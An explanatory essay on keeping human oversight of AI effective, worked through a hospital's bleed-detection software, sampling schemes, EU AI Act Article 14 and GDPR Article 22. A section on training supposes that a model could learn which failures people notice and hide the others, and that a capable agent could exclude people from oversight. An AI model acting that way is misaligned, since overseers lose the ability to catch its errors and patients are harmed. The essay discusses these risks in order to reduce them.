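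Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors. The hospital would occasionally show the radiologist a low score on a scan that does contain a bleed, and give her a break or more training if she missed it. Planted errors might also keep her alert by making errors less rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The hospital would have to keep planted results out of patients' files.

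Another suggestion is to track how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the AI, since a falling rate of disagreement may mean that they have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. A radiologist who knows that the hospital counts her disagreements can also disagree more often just to appear attentive. And software that detects that she is tired and sends her on a break is supervising her, much as scanners supervise warehouse workers, so this way of preserving human oversight partly relies on machines overseeing people.

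Mitchell and colleagues collect these measures without testing them, and a few are their own inventions. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. They also reject the claim that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary, saying it assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

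### How poor oversight could affect training

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that careless oversight could make AI systems harder to oversee. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgments of their output, and often evaluate agents by whether users approve of the results. If a tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly and developers count her approval as a success, training will reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next overseer less likely to look closely. This could happen without anyone intending it. A model might also learn which failures people tend to notice and hide the others.

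This argument comes from a position paper, which calls the loop "potential". Evidence supports some parts of the loop. For example, people prefer models that flatter them, and Claude's users gave high ratings to some conversations that could have disempowered them. But the paper cites no study that observed the whole loop in a working system.

In the hospital, software that gives only a score would have little room to become more persuasive, whereas software that drafts whole reports could learn to write ones that radiologists sign quickly. Both could have a simpler version of this problem if the supplier retrained them on signed reports, because every bleed that the radiologist overlooked would enter the training data as a normal scan. The supplier could reduce this risk by using later scans and operations for training instead of signatures. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend auditing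 approvals against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the system.

### Reviewing a random sample

The arrangements so far keep a person involved in nearly every case. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed consulting people in very few, which he calls putting them in the "counterfactual loop". When the system needs a human judgment, it consults a person with a small probability, and she can take as long as she likes. Otherwise it predicts what she would have said and uses that prediction in its decision. The system can't predict which cases will go to a person, so those cases are a fair test of its accuracy.

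In the hospital, a panel of three radiologists might spend half an hour on each sampled scan. The software would learn from these scans to predict the panel's verdict on every scan. This could work better than having a tired radiologist read them all at four in the morning. The hospital could test this by comparing how well the software and the night radiologist each predict the panel's verdicts.

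Such a system can predict wrongly, and it also repeats the panel's mistakes. If the software could detect bleeds that no radiologist can see, it would have to ignore them. The arrangement also requires a system that has no reason to avoid oversight, since a capable agent could find ways to exclude people. Christiano gives 0.001% as an example of a small probability. At that rate, this hospital would consult its panel about once every five years. A rate that low suits systems that make millions of decisions, or many hospitals that pool their reviews.

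In a simpler kind of sampling, which leaves out the predictions, the software clears scans on its own, and radiologists read everything it flags and a random sample of what it clears. With a 10% sample, they would read 3,800 scans a year instead of 20,000. If they read the sample without seeing the software's scores, they would also get regular practice.

This protects future patients better than present ones. The sample would include only three or four of the year's 36 missed bleeds, and nobody would look at the rest. But it would be good at catching a sudden fault. Suppose an update made the software wrong about one cleared scan in 50. A 10% sample, about 150 scans a month, would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors within a month. A 1% sample would have only a 26% chance. With either sample, about 30 patients with bleeding would be sent home that month.

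Someone must also act on what the sample shows. Gaube and colleagues propose that radiologists correct individual reports while others watch for problems that show up only across many scans. In their hospital example, a committee can limit the AI to certain patients, and the clinical lead can suspend its use.

People can also focus their review on the riskiest cases instead of choosing cases at random. In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of 80,000 women, reported by Kristina Lång and colleagues in 2023, an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings than under the usual system of two readers, and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.1. Most of the other arrangements have weaker evidence. But at least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that software can safely clear scans alone. If people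 review only the cases the software considers risky, they will miss the ones it wrongly rates as safe. Reviewing a small random sample of the rest would catch some of those.

### Warnings and narrow emergencies

The hospital could also have the software check the radiologist. She would read every scan without seeing a score, much as she would when judging first, but the software would warn her only if she reported no bleeding on a scan it had flagged.

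If her mistakes and the software's are independent, the software would flag 43 of the 45 bleeds she misses. It would also flag about 1,136 scans without bleeding, so only about one warning in 27 would be right. The warnings may still be worthwhile, because there would be about three a day across the hospital and each requires only a second look. If the software could change her reports instead of warning her, it would correct 43 and make more than a thousand correct ones wrong.

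Doctors may learn to dismiss warnings that are usually wrong. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, so the figures don't measure carelessness, but a doctor who dismisses 20 useless warnings may well dismiss the next one too. The hospital could warn doctors only about very high scores, but it would then miss some bleeds.

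For emergencies, the software could have slightly more power. If a scan has a very high score and nobody has opened it within ten minutes, the software might page the doctor on call. Even a very high score can be wrong, so it makes sense for the software to call a doctor rather than act by itself, as the system that pulls fighter jets out of dives does.

A right of appeal would protect people from the software's mistakes. If the software held back a report, the radiologist could ask a colleague who hadn't seen the score to read the scan. If radiologists won most of these appeals, the hospital would have reason to reduce the software's powers. Patients could ask for a second reading too, but a patient whose bleed everyone missed doesn't know she has anything to appeal. Appeals therefore correct false alarms better than missed findings. They also require somebody who can still read a scan without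 the software's help.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

European law does not specify which of these arrangements a hospital should choose. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

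| What overseers must be able to do | What it could mean in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The radiologist knows which patients the software handles badly |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | The supplier's instructions warn her about it |
| Interpret its output correctly | She knows that a low score doesn't rule out bleeding |
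| Decide not to use it, or override its output | She can report a bleed whatever the score is |
| Intervene or stop it safely | Staff can switch it off, and scans go to the ordinary queue |

None of this requires a person to check every result. Article 14 comes close only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

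Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility between developers and the organisations that use their systems asymmetric. Article 14 of the Act places duties mainly on the developer, who can put a warning on a radiologist's screen but can't give her more time, because the hospital controls her workload. The hospital also has duties under the Act, including informing staff about the requirements of human oversight, according to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*.

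These duties don't apply yet. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including most medical devices. Software on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that buys its scan software in 2027 may therefore never have a version that Article 14 covers.

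The European Parliament proposed moving medical devices, including medical software, to a part of the Act under which few of these duties would apply directly. Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that the devices would still be labelled "high-risk" but no longer have meaningful duties attached. The final agreement left them under the Act, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) explains, but it lets the Commission limit duties that other laws already impose to an equivalent standard.

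The rules may change again before 2028, because the EU is also revising its law on medical devices. On 3 December, the Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements for medical AI, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wanted health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The committee's position is not yet law.

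### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 14 gives powers to the overseer, whereas Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives rights to the person the decision is about. People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data.

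In a case against Uber, an Amsterdam court held that a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone sign off on a decision if that person has no real influence over it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a radiologist who signs whatever the software proposes might not count as human involvement. It is less certain that a report of "no bleeding" is legally a decision about the patient, even though a wrong report could kill her.

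Article 22 may change too. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording it as part of a wider package on data law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the package's GDPR changes are still under negotiation, and Freshfields (2026) expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

### Reassurance without control

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that they can do harm. In his view, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring it anyway makes flawed systems look acceptable and shifts the blame for errors from those who chose the system to the employees who work with it.

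Later critics agree. Lin and colleagues argue that once people understand too little of a task, the human in the loop becomes a "legal fiction" that gives the institution someone to blame. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

This objection applies only partly to Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective and not just a person to be present. Its list covers much of the causal power and epistemic access that an effective overseer needs. It does less for self-control, since knowing about over-reliance doesn't stop a tired person from over-relying, and it barely addresses the overseer's intentions. It also doesn't require anyone to show that overseers actually catch errors. Still, even if a radiologist can't spot a system's individual mistakes, the power to stop the system is useful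 because an audit may reveal them later.

Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that people can oversee it, before they adopt it. To comply, the hospital would have its radiologists read scans with known outcomes, including some that the software got wrong, under each arrangement it was considering. If their review did not improve on the software's results, the hospital could not count it as a safeguard. The software misses only 36 bleeds a year there, so the hospital would probably need to share scans with other hospitals to have enough test cases.
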